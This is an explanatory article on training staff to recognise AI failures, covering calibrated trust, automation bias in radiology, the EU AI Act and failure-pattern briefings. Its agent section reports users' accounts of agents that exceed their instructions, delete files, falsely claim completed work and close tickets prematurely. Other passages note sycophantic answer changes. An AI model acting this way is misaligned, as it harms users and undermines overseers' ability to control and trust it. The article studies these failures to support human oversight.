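# Training staff to know how AI systems fail

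## What calibrated trust is and how it is measured

Staff training on AI failure covers what the mistakes of AI tools look like at work, how to notice them and what to do about them. The tools range from chat assistants built on large language models (programs that write text after training on very large amounts of it) to systems that flag suspicious invoices or mark possible tumours on a scan. A tool can be accurate enough to be worth using but still make enough mistakes that somebody has to check it. Employers want staff to rely on it where it is right, and to check or refuse its output where it is wrong. To encourage this, some teach people how AI systems go wrong or let trainees run into errors during practice. Others run general courses in AI literacy, start with tasks where mistakes do little harm, build checks into daily work, or collect error reports from staff so that someone can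 fix the system.

The goal of training is calibrated trust, which is trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. An employee with calibrated trust in a chat assistant might let it correct the grammar of a letter without checking the result, but check every figure it takes from a spreadsheet. This is hard to test because the goal is not simply to raise or lower trust. People can learn a lot about AI errors from a course and keep the same habits, and even new habits may not improve their work.

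### Trust and reliance

According to Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, the most widely accepted definition of trust comes from the human-factors researchers Lee and See, who define it as a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does with an output, which may be to accept it, change it, check it or reject it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people question chatbots in real conversations, makes the same distinction and treats reliance as a behavioural choice. A colleague can observe a person's reliance but can learn about their trust only from what they report.

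Trust and reliance influence each other. *How Can I Trust You?* describes a loop in which drivers of partly automated cars see how the automation performs, their trust shifts, and the shift affects how much of the driving they leave to the car. But trust and reliance don't always match. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, points out that someone may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway, or trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. The review distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

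Trust in AI can be miscalibrated in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. For example, an assistant summarises a lease and gives the notice period as 30 days when the lease says 90, and the office manager copies 30 into her memo. Under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. For example, an assistant correctly points out that a spreadsheet total leaves out the last row, but the accountant, tired of its false alarms, deletes the comment and the wrong total goes to the client. Under-reliance is harder to spot afterwards because nobody can point to a bad AI answer.

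Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. A recruiter who receives a ranked list of applicants and opens only the top five files shows this bias, even if the ranking is good. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments with automated aids, links the bias to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on the aid's wrong advice, as when a payroll clerk changes a correct tax code because the software marks it as a mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a clerk pays a supplier twice because the software raised no alert about the duplicate invoice and he had stopped checking himself. The review also claims that training cannot prevent automation bias.

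Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A pocket calculator is reliable enough that not checking it isn't complacent. But a project manager is probably complacent if, after three months of clean AI-written meeting minutes, she stops comparing them with her own notes even though the tool still garbles one action item in twenty. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in most offices on most days.

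Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* explains that in work on alarm systems, "reliance" means only leaving the system alone when it raises no alert, so over-reliance would cover little besides omission errors. It is also unclear how much automation bias has to do with automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

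### What wrong advice did to radiologists

The best-known demonstration of the problem in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast findings that determines the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image and believed an AI system had produced it, but the researchers had simulated the system and controlled when it was wrong. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and incorrect for 12 of the remaining 40.

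| Readers | Number | Correct when the aid was right | Correct when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that readers' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the AI aid was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers, who averaged over 15 years in the job, misjudged more than half of the mammograms for which the aid suggested a wrong category. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the aid when it suggested a higher category than the true one. They averaged 4.0 on the researchers' scale of bias, against 1.2 for the very experienced readers.

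These percentages compare mammograms where the AI's suggestion was right with mammograms where it was wrong. They don't measure the harm done by giving radiologists an AI tool, because the researchers acknowledged, as Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had made no comparison with reading without AI. The correct suggestions may well have raised the 79.7%, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Sánchez adds that the readings had no consequences for any patient and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. He concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't estimate the effect in routine screening. It also isn't obvious whether the high error rate made the effect look larger or smaller. Frequent errors give readers more reason for suspicion, so they might be more likely to miss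 a rare error from a tool they trust.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared reading with and without a real AI product. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and the same 60 with it six weeks later, while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. In 14 cases the AI had missed a cancer. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. This drop reflects many omission errors, even though having seen the cases before should, if anything, have helped the readers. In 14 other cases the AI had flagged a cancer that was not there. The readers did better on these with the AI, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it.

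So the AI misled these readers when it failed to flag a problem, but not when it raised a false alarm. The test set was unusual because the AI was wrong on nearly half of it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also reports that the readers had years of experience with mammograms but little practice reading them with AI.

False alarms did sway inexperienced readers in another small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the tool but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. Experience may protect people better against a visible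 suggestion, which they can examine and dismiss, than against a missing one. But three small experiments on different tasks are too few to settle this, and the senior readers in the Dratsch study did follow plenty of visible bad advice.

### Measuring reliance

In AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), Dratsch suggested that radiologists could use his result to be more critical of AI suggestions. More critical radiologists might reject correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, so testing whether this helps requires measuring both how often they accept wrong suggestions and how often they reject correct ones.

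The standard procedure has three steps. A person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. Srinivasan and Thomason had each participant do this for 30 questions, and they analysed only the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's. When the two agree, people almost always keep what they have, so those cases carry next to no information about how they treat advice. From the disagreements come three numbers:

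- **Switch rate:** the share of all disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- **Over-reliance:** the share of disagreements with the AI wrong in which the person changes to the AI's answer.
- **Under-reliance:** the share of disagreements with the AI right in which the person does not change.

Suppose the staff of a small office answer questions with two options each and disagree with the AI 40 times. The AI is right in 25 of these disagreements and wrong in 15. Before any training, staff switch to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 and in 9 of the 15. They then take a course that focuses on AI mistakes and makes them suspicious of everything the tool produces. Afterwards, on a comparable set of questions, they switch in 10 of the 25 cases where the AI is right and 4 of the 15 where it is wrong. The last row of the table shows hypothetical results for a better course, which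 taught staff to recognise wrong answers without changing how often they used right ones.

| | Switches when AI right (of 25) | Switches when AI wrong (of 15) | Switch rate | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final answers right (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 9 | 73% | 60% | 20% | 26 |
| After the suspicious course | 10 | 4 | 35% | 27% | 60% | 21 |
| After a selective course | 20 | 4 | 60% | 27% | 20% | 31 |

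When a question has two possible answers, a person who disagrees with the AI is right whenever the AI is wrong. The number of right final answers is therefore the number of times staff switched to the AI's answer when it was right, plus the number of times they rejected it when it was wrong. That gives 20 + 6 = 26 before the course and 10 + 11 = 21 after it. Staff get five more questions wrong after the course, but an employer who measured only over-reliance would see it fall from 60% to 27% and call the course a success. Staff would have done better after the course by accepting every answer the AI gave, which gives 25 right answers.

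Calibration requires people to follow right advice more often than wrong advice, so reducing over-reliance does not necessarily improve calibration. Before the course, staff followed 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. The suspicious course lowered both figures and narrowed the gap to 13 points. The selective course resulted in the same level of over-reliance as the suspicious course but widened the gap to 53 points.

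Blanket suspicion is sometimes the better choice. With the same two sets of rates, the suspicious staff would have done better if the AI had been right in fewer than about 45% of the disagreements. Suspicion is also worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than twice the harm of a wrong rejection, because the suspicious course prevents five acceptances of wrong output but causes ten rejections of right output. A law firm afraid of invented case citations might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it would need to know both rates to assess it.

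Researchers do not always report both over-reliance and under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance but nothing called under-reliance. Sixteen measured the accuracy of final decisions, which shows how well the person and AI did together but not where the errors came from. Definitions of over-reliance also differ, so two studies that both report a rate of 30% may have counted different things. An older approach, which the review calls the traditional view, counts people as over-reliant even if they had made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. A newer approach leaves such cases out and reports relative AI reliance (how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice) and relative self-reliance (how often people who start out right keep their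 answer when the advice is wrong). In a two-option task, these rates are 100% minus under-reliance and 100% minus over-reliance, respectively, so under-reliance of 20% is the same as relative AI reliance of 80%.

Reliance is also harder to interpret when a question has more than two possible answers. The doctors whom Srinivasan and Thomason tested chose among four diagnoses, so a doctor and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. Rejecting the AI's wrong advice then lowers over-reliance but doesn't make the doctor's final answer correct.

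The main obstacle for an employer is practical, because the measures require questions with known answers and a record of each person's own answer before they see the AI's. Office staff usually see the AI's draft first, and nobody records what they would have written without it. A test set can supply both, though it loses some realism. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, raise the possibility that answering first changes how people see the advice that follows. Small tests also give imprecise results. In the example above, with 15 wrong AI answers, one decision changes the over-reliance rate by almost seven percentage points.

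### Why surveys of trust cannot stand in

Asking staff how much they trust the tool is much easier. But their answers correlate with how readily they follow the AI, and people who follow it readily also do so when it is wrong.

Srinivasan and Thomason had participants rate their trust from 0 to 10 after every question and looked at what they did on the next one. Across the levels of trust, ratings correlated with the switch rate at between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Higher trust went with less under-reliance but more over-reliance. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. No level of trust eliminated both errors. In the invented office, a trust survey would have shown a drop after the suspicious course, which would have pleased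 a manager worried about over-reliance.

Those correlations also overstate how well surveys predict an individual's behaviour, because the researchers pooled many answers at each level of trust, which smooths out the differences between people. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' trust and their tendency to follow the AI's advice, which means trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Participants with more trust also used the underlying evidence less, though that link was even weaker.

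People can change how much they rely on an aid without reporting any change in trust, so a survey alone can miss the shift. Holland and colleagues had 80 people judge whether a picture held more blue or more orange squares, which was hard because the ratio was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its own answer after their first one. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the ratings did not change significantly in either group. However, they switched their answers after seeing the aid's slightly more often as it improved and slightly less often as it got worse, though only the difference between the groups was statistically clear.

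People can also rely on an assistant they consider unreliable. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assistant argued for the wrong answer in four straight conversations. Students then rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but adopted its answer in 61% of final trials.

Ratings are useful alongside the behavioural measures, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected them. A high rate of under-reliance may mean that staff distrust the tool, or that they think well of it but have more confidence in themselves. The switching data look the same in both cases, so the employer has to ask staff how they rate the tool and themselves.

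## What staff are taught about AI failures and what they need to know

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires employers to support their staff's knowledge of AI, although lawmakers made that duty lighter in July 2026. Article 4, on AI literacy, covers any AI system used at work. Articles 14 and 26, on human oversight, cover only high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and for assessing whether someone can repay a loan. The Act also distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. A firm of surveyors that pays for a chat assistant is a deployer.

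### What the law requires

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this wording on 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows both versions. Firms must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

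According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the duty covers contractors as well as employees and applies to organisations of any size in any sector. Firms don't need to buy a standard course, obtain certificates or appoint an AI officer. The regulator advises them to keep training records, though, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

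The old wording named a result, a sufficient level of knowledge, while the new wording requires only effort. Neither version requires an employer to find out whether staff rely on AI more sensibly after training. A firm could probably comply by running a well-documented course that changed nobody's habits. In 2025, the European Commission warned in its *AI literacy questions and answers* that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". That advice predates the amendment, but the lighter legal wording doesn't change how well reading instructions works as training.

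Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers do several things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
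- stop the system safely.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since people can know about a bias and still have it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This requirement doesn't depend on anyone remembering a lesson about bias.

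The European Commission's *Article 26*, the provision that deals most directly with training, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act as it stood after the July amendment, has the same wording. Authority matters because a loan officer who has learned to recognise a bad credit score can do little about it if only her manager may override the software.

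The amendment also delayed the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 12 months for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise places the new deadlines in 2027 and 2028.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | What they owe | When it applies |
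|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures that support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with the lighter wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A system that people can understand, override and stop | From December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

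So until December 2027, an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants has to meet only one of these three duties, the one in Article 4.

The EU is the only jurisdiction with a binding, economy-wide duty of this kind, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from a European think tank. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) published a voluntary AI Literacy Framework in February. It recommends teaching workers that AI can produce "confident but incorrect outputs" and that they need to verify results and avoid over-reliance. Workers should also learn to judge whether an output is complete and suits the task, which is harder than checking a fact because the reader has to notice what is missing.

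The British government's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026), which applies to England, lists six skills. Four help people get work done with AI tools: writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, using simple automation software and adjusting a tool's settings. The other two are understanding the risks of AI and analysing information with it, which includes checking outputs and spotting errors. Anyone who completes an approved course on all six receives a digital badge. A payroll clerk can learn from general guidance like this to check the output, but not which figures her software tends to get wrong.

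### What employers provide

The American Management Association surveyed 1,365 people around the world about AI at work. According to Associations Now's *Training Gaps Around AI Still Linger*, 78% of companies provided some AI training, but fewer than 40% had offered training on ethics, compliance or governance. Among employees, 57% felt behind in their knowledge of AI, including 72% of frontline staff and 42% of senior leaders.

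The 78% doesn't show how many workers received training, because a company that trains only its marketing department still counts as providing training. The association also sells courses, so it has an interest in finding that workers lack training. Interface has no training figure of its own but reports that corporate courses often focus on productivity and tool use, when staff also need to learn about limitations and failure modes. It cites official statistics on AI use, not training, which show that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

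Some employers build training around a particular tool. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026), a blog post published by the government agency Skills England, describes an organisation that introduced an AI tool for complex regulatory submissions. Its staff learned on real projects, with continuing help from the training provider, and practised interpreting and validating the tool's output. Slater reports immediate practical value but gives no error rates, so the post is not evidence that the approach works.

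### Failures that staff need to recognise

Interface proposes that everyone in an organisation should know AI can fabricate output, and that people whose jobs require a particular system should learn how that system fails and how to verify its results. A list of errors is more useful if it includes their causes, because staff can then recognise variants they haven't seen. The explanations below apply mainly to chat assistants and other tools built on language models.

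Invented facts and sources are probably the best-known failure. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. After the words "as the court held in", likely text looks like the name of a case, and the model can produce one whether or not the case exists. Many tests of AI ability also give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores may encourage guessing. A policy officer who asks for five studies of the four-day week might get three accurate references, one with the wrong authors and one to a study that does not exist.

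Web search makes it easier for an assistant to cite real sources, but the assistant can still link a claim to a real page that doesn't support it. The policy officer therefore has to open each study and find the passage that supports the sentence in her briefing, rather than only confirm that the study exists.

AI tools can also be good at one task and bad at another that looks almost the same. People usually expect a colleague who can summarise a report well to be able to count its recommendations. That inference is less reliable with AI, because its performance depends on things the user can't see, such as how much similar material was in the model's training data or whether the product passes calculations to a separate program. Suppose a facilities manager gives an assistant 300 staff comments about an office move and gets an excellent summary. She then asks how many comments mention parking.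 If the assistant estimates the number from its reading of the text instead of running a count, the answer may be well off, even though the question seems easier than the summary. The good summary has also made her less likely to check. Researchers have developed ways to find such failure patterns automatically.

AI assistants also often agree with a user's mistake. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Suppose a British personnel manager types, "Can you confirm that new starters earn no paid holiday in their first three months?" Employees in Britain start to earn it on their first day, but her phrasing makes a yes more likely, and she will take a yes as independent confirmation. The assistant can also give a correct answer, then apologise and replace it with a wrong one when she doubts it. A better question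 leaves out the answer she expects: "When do new starters begin to earn paid holiday, and which rule says so?"

A confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy. Assistants learn to write in the style of reference books and professional advice, and they can use that style even when they are wrong. A bookkeeper might ask how to tax two invoices, one routine and one for a foreign client with an unusual exemption, and get two equally confident answers. A human colleague would probably have hesitated over the exemption. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't help much, because the reply is more text of the same kind, and her doubt may push the assistant into changing a correct answer. Cautious wording can also mislead her, because if she discards every answer that comes with a warning, she will lose some correct ones.

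Answers can also be sensible in general but wrong for a particular workplace. An assistant has only its training and whatever the user or a connected system gives it, and it tends to fill gaps with what is usual. If a client agreed by telephone last week to pay in instalments, an assistant that has seen only the invoice may draft the stern demand for full payment that would be correct for most clients. The U.S. Department of Labor recommends that workers supply background information and relevant documents. This helps, but workers may forget some of the context, so someone who knows the client has to read the draft before it goes out. Junior staff can be very good at this check because it depends on knowing the office rather than AI.

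### Agents that exceed or misreport their work

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps on its own, for example by searching a mailbox, editing files and sending messages. Its mistakes can be actions, which are often harder to undo than a wrong sentence in a draft. Instructions are usually short, so the agent has to infer what they cover. An office manager who asks an agent to tidy the shared client folder may want the files renamed, but the agent may delete what look like old drafts, including the only signed copy of a contract.

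*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collects users' accounts of such failures. The researchers took 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find cases in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user did not expect. It found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories and seven groups.

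| Group of failures | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running long after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | The agent takes a consequential step without asking |
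| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent gives way to the user despite contrary evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent closes support tickets before customers confirm a fix |

Several of the 23 categories involve an agent exceeding its instructions. Work outside the task made up 7.5% of all reports, consequential steps without permission 4.2%, and ignoring an explicit instruction 13.0%. Staff can reduce these risks by stating what the agent must leave alone and by requiring it to ask before it deletes, sends or pays for anything. But since agents sometimes ignore explicit instructions, it is safer not to give them permission to delete files at all.

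False accounts of completed work made up 10.3% of the reports. One user found that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had left one unchanged. An agent's closing message is generated text, and it can say "all 15 files updated" because such jobs usually end with a message like that, even when it isn't true. Staff should therefore check the files, sent messages or payment record rather than rely on the agent's summary.

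The percentages are shares of complaints and don't measure how often agents fail. Most of the posts came from communities for programmers and other enthusiasts, and people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences. Mittal and colleagues also set their search to avoid false matches, so it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found in a test sample.

A survey of 73 experienced users, most of them software engineers or researchers, examined how common the failures are. Each person read scenarios for five of the categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them. How often people had experienced a failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Cases where the AI agreed with the user against the evidence made up only 1.4% of the Reddit reports, but 15 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it. Only 1 of the 14 people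 who rated exposure of information had experienced it. That failure may be rare, or people may seldom notice it.

The failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. This complicates training based on experience, because the mistakes staff run into most often may not be the ones that matter most.

The survey also suggests that employers would probably get a fuller list of failures by showing staff short scenarios and asking which ones they recognise than by just asking what has gone wrong. Before participants saw any scenarios, they had to recall a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it had experienced it.

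### What experts wanted to know about an assistant

People want to know more about a new tool than what errors it makes. For *Hello AI* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know in advance about the system's general strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its designers had optimised it to do. They compared this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, where it helps to know the colleague's standards and how they fit with one's own.

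The same information would be useful in an accounts department. One supplier might set its software to catch almost every duplicate invoice and accept many false alarms. A clerk using it should expect to dismiss most alerts, even when the tool is working as intended. Another supplier might set its software to raise an alert only when a duplicate is nearly certain. A clerk using that tool can take its alerts seriously but shouldn't conclude much from the absence of one. If a course taught both clerks only that "the software makes mistakes", it would leave out what they most need to know, which is the kind of mistake their own tool tends to make.

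Cai and colleagues asked pathologists what information they wanted but did not test whether having it improved their diagnoses. People can want information that makes them more comfortable with a tool but no better at using it. A general chat assistant is also harder to describe than a diagnostic system, because it has no single task with a single standard. An employer can address this by describing the assistant one task at a time.

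### Why lists of failures expire

Lists of AI failures go out of date because suppliers keep changing the systems. When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, its training data ended in 2021 and it could not search the web, so courses commonly taught that it had no information about recent events. Many assistants can now search the web, and that limitation no longer applies to them. An accountant who still follows the old lesson may reject a correct answer about this year's tax rates, which is under-reliance caused by the course. He may also miss a newer error, in which the assistant finds last year's rates on an old web page and presents them as current.

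Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of complaints about agents in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026, while failures such as running on without progress took up a growing share. They suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users responded by giving them larger jobs, which leave more room for waste. The smaller share doesn't prove that agents ignored fewer instructions, because it could also have shrunk if other complaints increased. Still, a course based on reports from early 2025 would have spent too little time on agents that fail to stop.

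An outdated list of AI errors does harm even if it only makes staff more careful. People who spend months checking for an error that never appears are likely to stop, and they may also stop checking for errors that still occur. A new version can also make mistakes on tasks the old one handled correctly.

The Bundesnetzagentur recommends refresher training when systems or their uses change. Interface suggests that organisations review the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems at least once a year, or whenever the system changes. A chat assistant can change a lot in a year, and the supplier may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

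A practical way to keep a list of warnings current is to save a set of past tasks with known answers and run them again after each update. A few correct results are a weak reason to delete a warning, so the set has to be large. If a tool still makes an error on one contract in ten, a test on 20 contracts has a 12% chance of showing no error at all. With 30 contracts, the chance falls to 4%.

### A briefing for one task

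A briefing on a single task can be much more specific than a general course. The invented example below is for purchasing staff who use an assistant to summarise supplier contracts. It names the version the department tested, so that readers can tell whether the advice still applies, and pairs each known error with a check that takes a few minutes. It also lists what the tool gets right, because staff who see only errors may start to reread everything and lose the time the tool was meant to save. Even 40 correct results out of 40 leave some doubt, because a tool that is wrong on one contract in 20 would have a 13% chance of getting them all right, so the briefing has staff read the largest contracts in full.

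**Summarising supplier contracts with Contract Assistant**

This page applies to version 3.2 with web search off. The version number is at the bottom of the screen. If yours is different, you should ask Priya in Purchasing before using this page.

**Tested:** 14 September 2026, on 40 of our past contracts.

**Use it for:** a first summary of a signed contract. Do not use it to decide whether we should sign one.

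The names of the parties, the start date and the governing law are usually right, and were correct in all 40 contracts. You don't need to recheck them in contracts worth £50,000 or less, but contracts worth more than that need to be read in full.

| Known error | In our test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the original notice period or price when a later amendment changed it | 6 of 12 contracts with amendments | Search the file for "amendment" and "variation", then compare dates and prices |
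| Leaves out exceptions, such as a limit on liability that does not cover data breaches | 5 of 40 contracts | Read the liability and termination clauses in full |
| Cites a clause that does not exist or does not support the summary | 2 of 40 contracts | Open every clause you plan to rely on |
| Agrees with a mistake in your question | 4 of 10 test questions | Ask "When can we leave, and under which clause?", not "Can we leave in March?" |
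| Calls a term "standard" when our own policy forbids it | 7 of 40 contracts | Compare the terms with our purchasing checklist |

**If you find another error:** send Priya the contract, your question and the summary.

**Review date:** 14 December 2026, or the day the version number changes if that comes sooner. Do not use this page after that date.

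## Teaching the patterns in which a particular system errs

The invented briefing on supplier contracts warns staff about contracts with amendments because the assistant got half of them wrong. The warning describes a failure pattern, a kind of task on which a given AI system is wrong unusually often. A purchasing department can find such a pattern by reading 40 contracts. Since 2021, researchers have tried to find failure patterns with software that searches much larger sets of test cases, and have taught these patterns to people who use the system. People learned some of them, but this did not reliably make their final answers more accurate. The clearest gain was in spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, which few offices need to do.

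### From test cases to guidelines

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, divide the work into four stages:

1. Run the AI system on cases with known answers, and separate the cases it got right from those it got wrong.
2. Look for groups of similar cases in which errors are common, and describe each group in plain language.
3. Turn each description into a guideline about when to use the system, and have people practise applying it.
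4. Test whether people have learned when to rely on the system.

Suppose a company has an assistant that assigns invoices to budget codes. The company runs it on 1,000 past invoices whose correct codes the accounts team knows, and the assistant gets 100 wrong. Somebody notices that many of the errors are on credit notes, which reduce what the company owes. A new guideline tells staff to choose the code for a credit note themselves. Staff practise on a few dozen old invoices, with feedback after each one. The company then tests whether they catch more of the assistant's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct codes.

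A problem at any stage can spoil the result. If the 1,000 invoices include no credit notes, nobody will discover the pattern. If the description is "complicated invoices", staff won't know which invoices it covers. Staff may also forget a good guideline or apply it to invoices that only look similar.

Fixing the assistant would be better still, but developers often can't. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) explain in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that correcting one kind of error can cause new errors elsewhere, and that the training examples for a correction may be expensive or hard to find. An employer who pays a supplier for the assistant usually can't retrain it at all, but can warn staff about credit notes the same afternoon.

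### Which patterns deserve a warning

Staff will remember only a few guidelines, so somebody has to choose which patterns to teach. Stringham and colleagues use two measures. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fall in the group of cases a pattern describes, and the error ratio compares wrong and right answers within that group.

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ right answers in the group

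Suppose the 1,000 invoices include 60 credit notes and the assistant got 30 of them wrong. Coverage is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%. The error ratio is 30 wrong answers ÷ 30 right ones, or 1. This differs from the error rate, since a ratio of 0.5 means that one answer in three is wrong, and a ratio of 0.33 means one in four.

| Group | Invoices | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit notes | 60 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
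| Invoices from abroad | 400 | 60 | 60% | 0.18 |
| Handwritten invoices from one builder | 5 | 4 | 4% | 4.00 |

A warning about all foreign invoices would cover twice as many errors as the warning about credit notes. But the assistant gets 340 of those 400 invoices right, so staff who stopped using it for them would do a lot of unnecessary work. The assistant gets the builder's invoices wrong nearly every time, but a warning about them could prevent only four errors. The warning about credit notes is the best of the three, though it doesn't cover 70 of the 100 errors.

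Stringham and colleagues treated groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching, but recommend setting the threshold to suit the work. In medical diagnosis, a group in which one answer in four is wrong may already deserve a warning.

A search through many small groups will also turn up patterns that aren't real. If the company sorted its invoices into 50 groups of 20, and the assistant's errors had nothing to do with the groups, about two groups would still contain five or more errors by chance, giving them error ratios of 0.33 or higher. The company can check a pattern by running the assistant on new invoices of the same kind before it warns anyone.

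### Learning from nine examples

The earliest of these experiments, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), tested whether people could work out the patterns in an AI's errors themselves from well-chosen examples. The researchers recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them questions about Wikipedia passages. Participants could answer each question themselves or press a button to let the AI answer.

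The AI was a simulation. The researchers sorted the passages into 11 topics, such as politics and music, and made the AI always right on some and always wrong on others. They had first examined a real model built for these questions, but found only a few small groups of errors.

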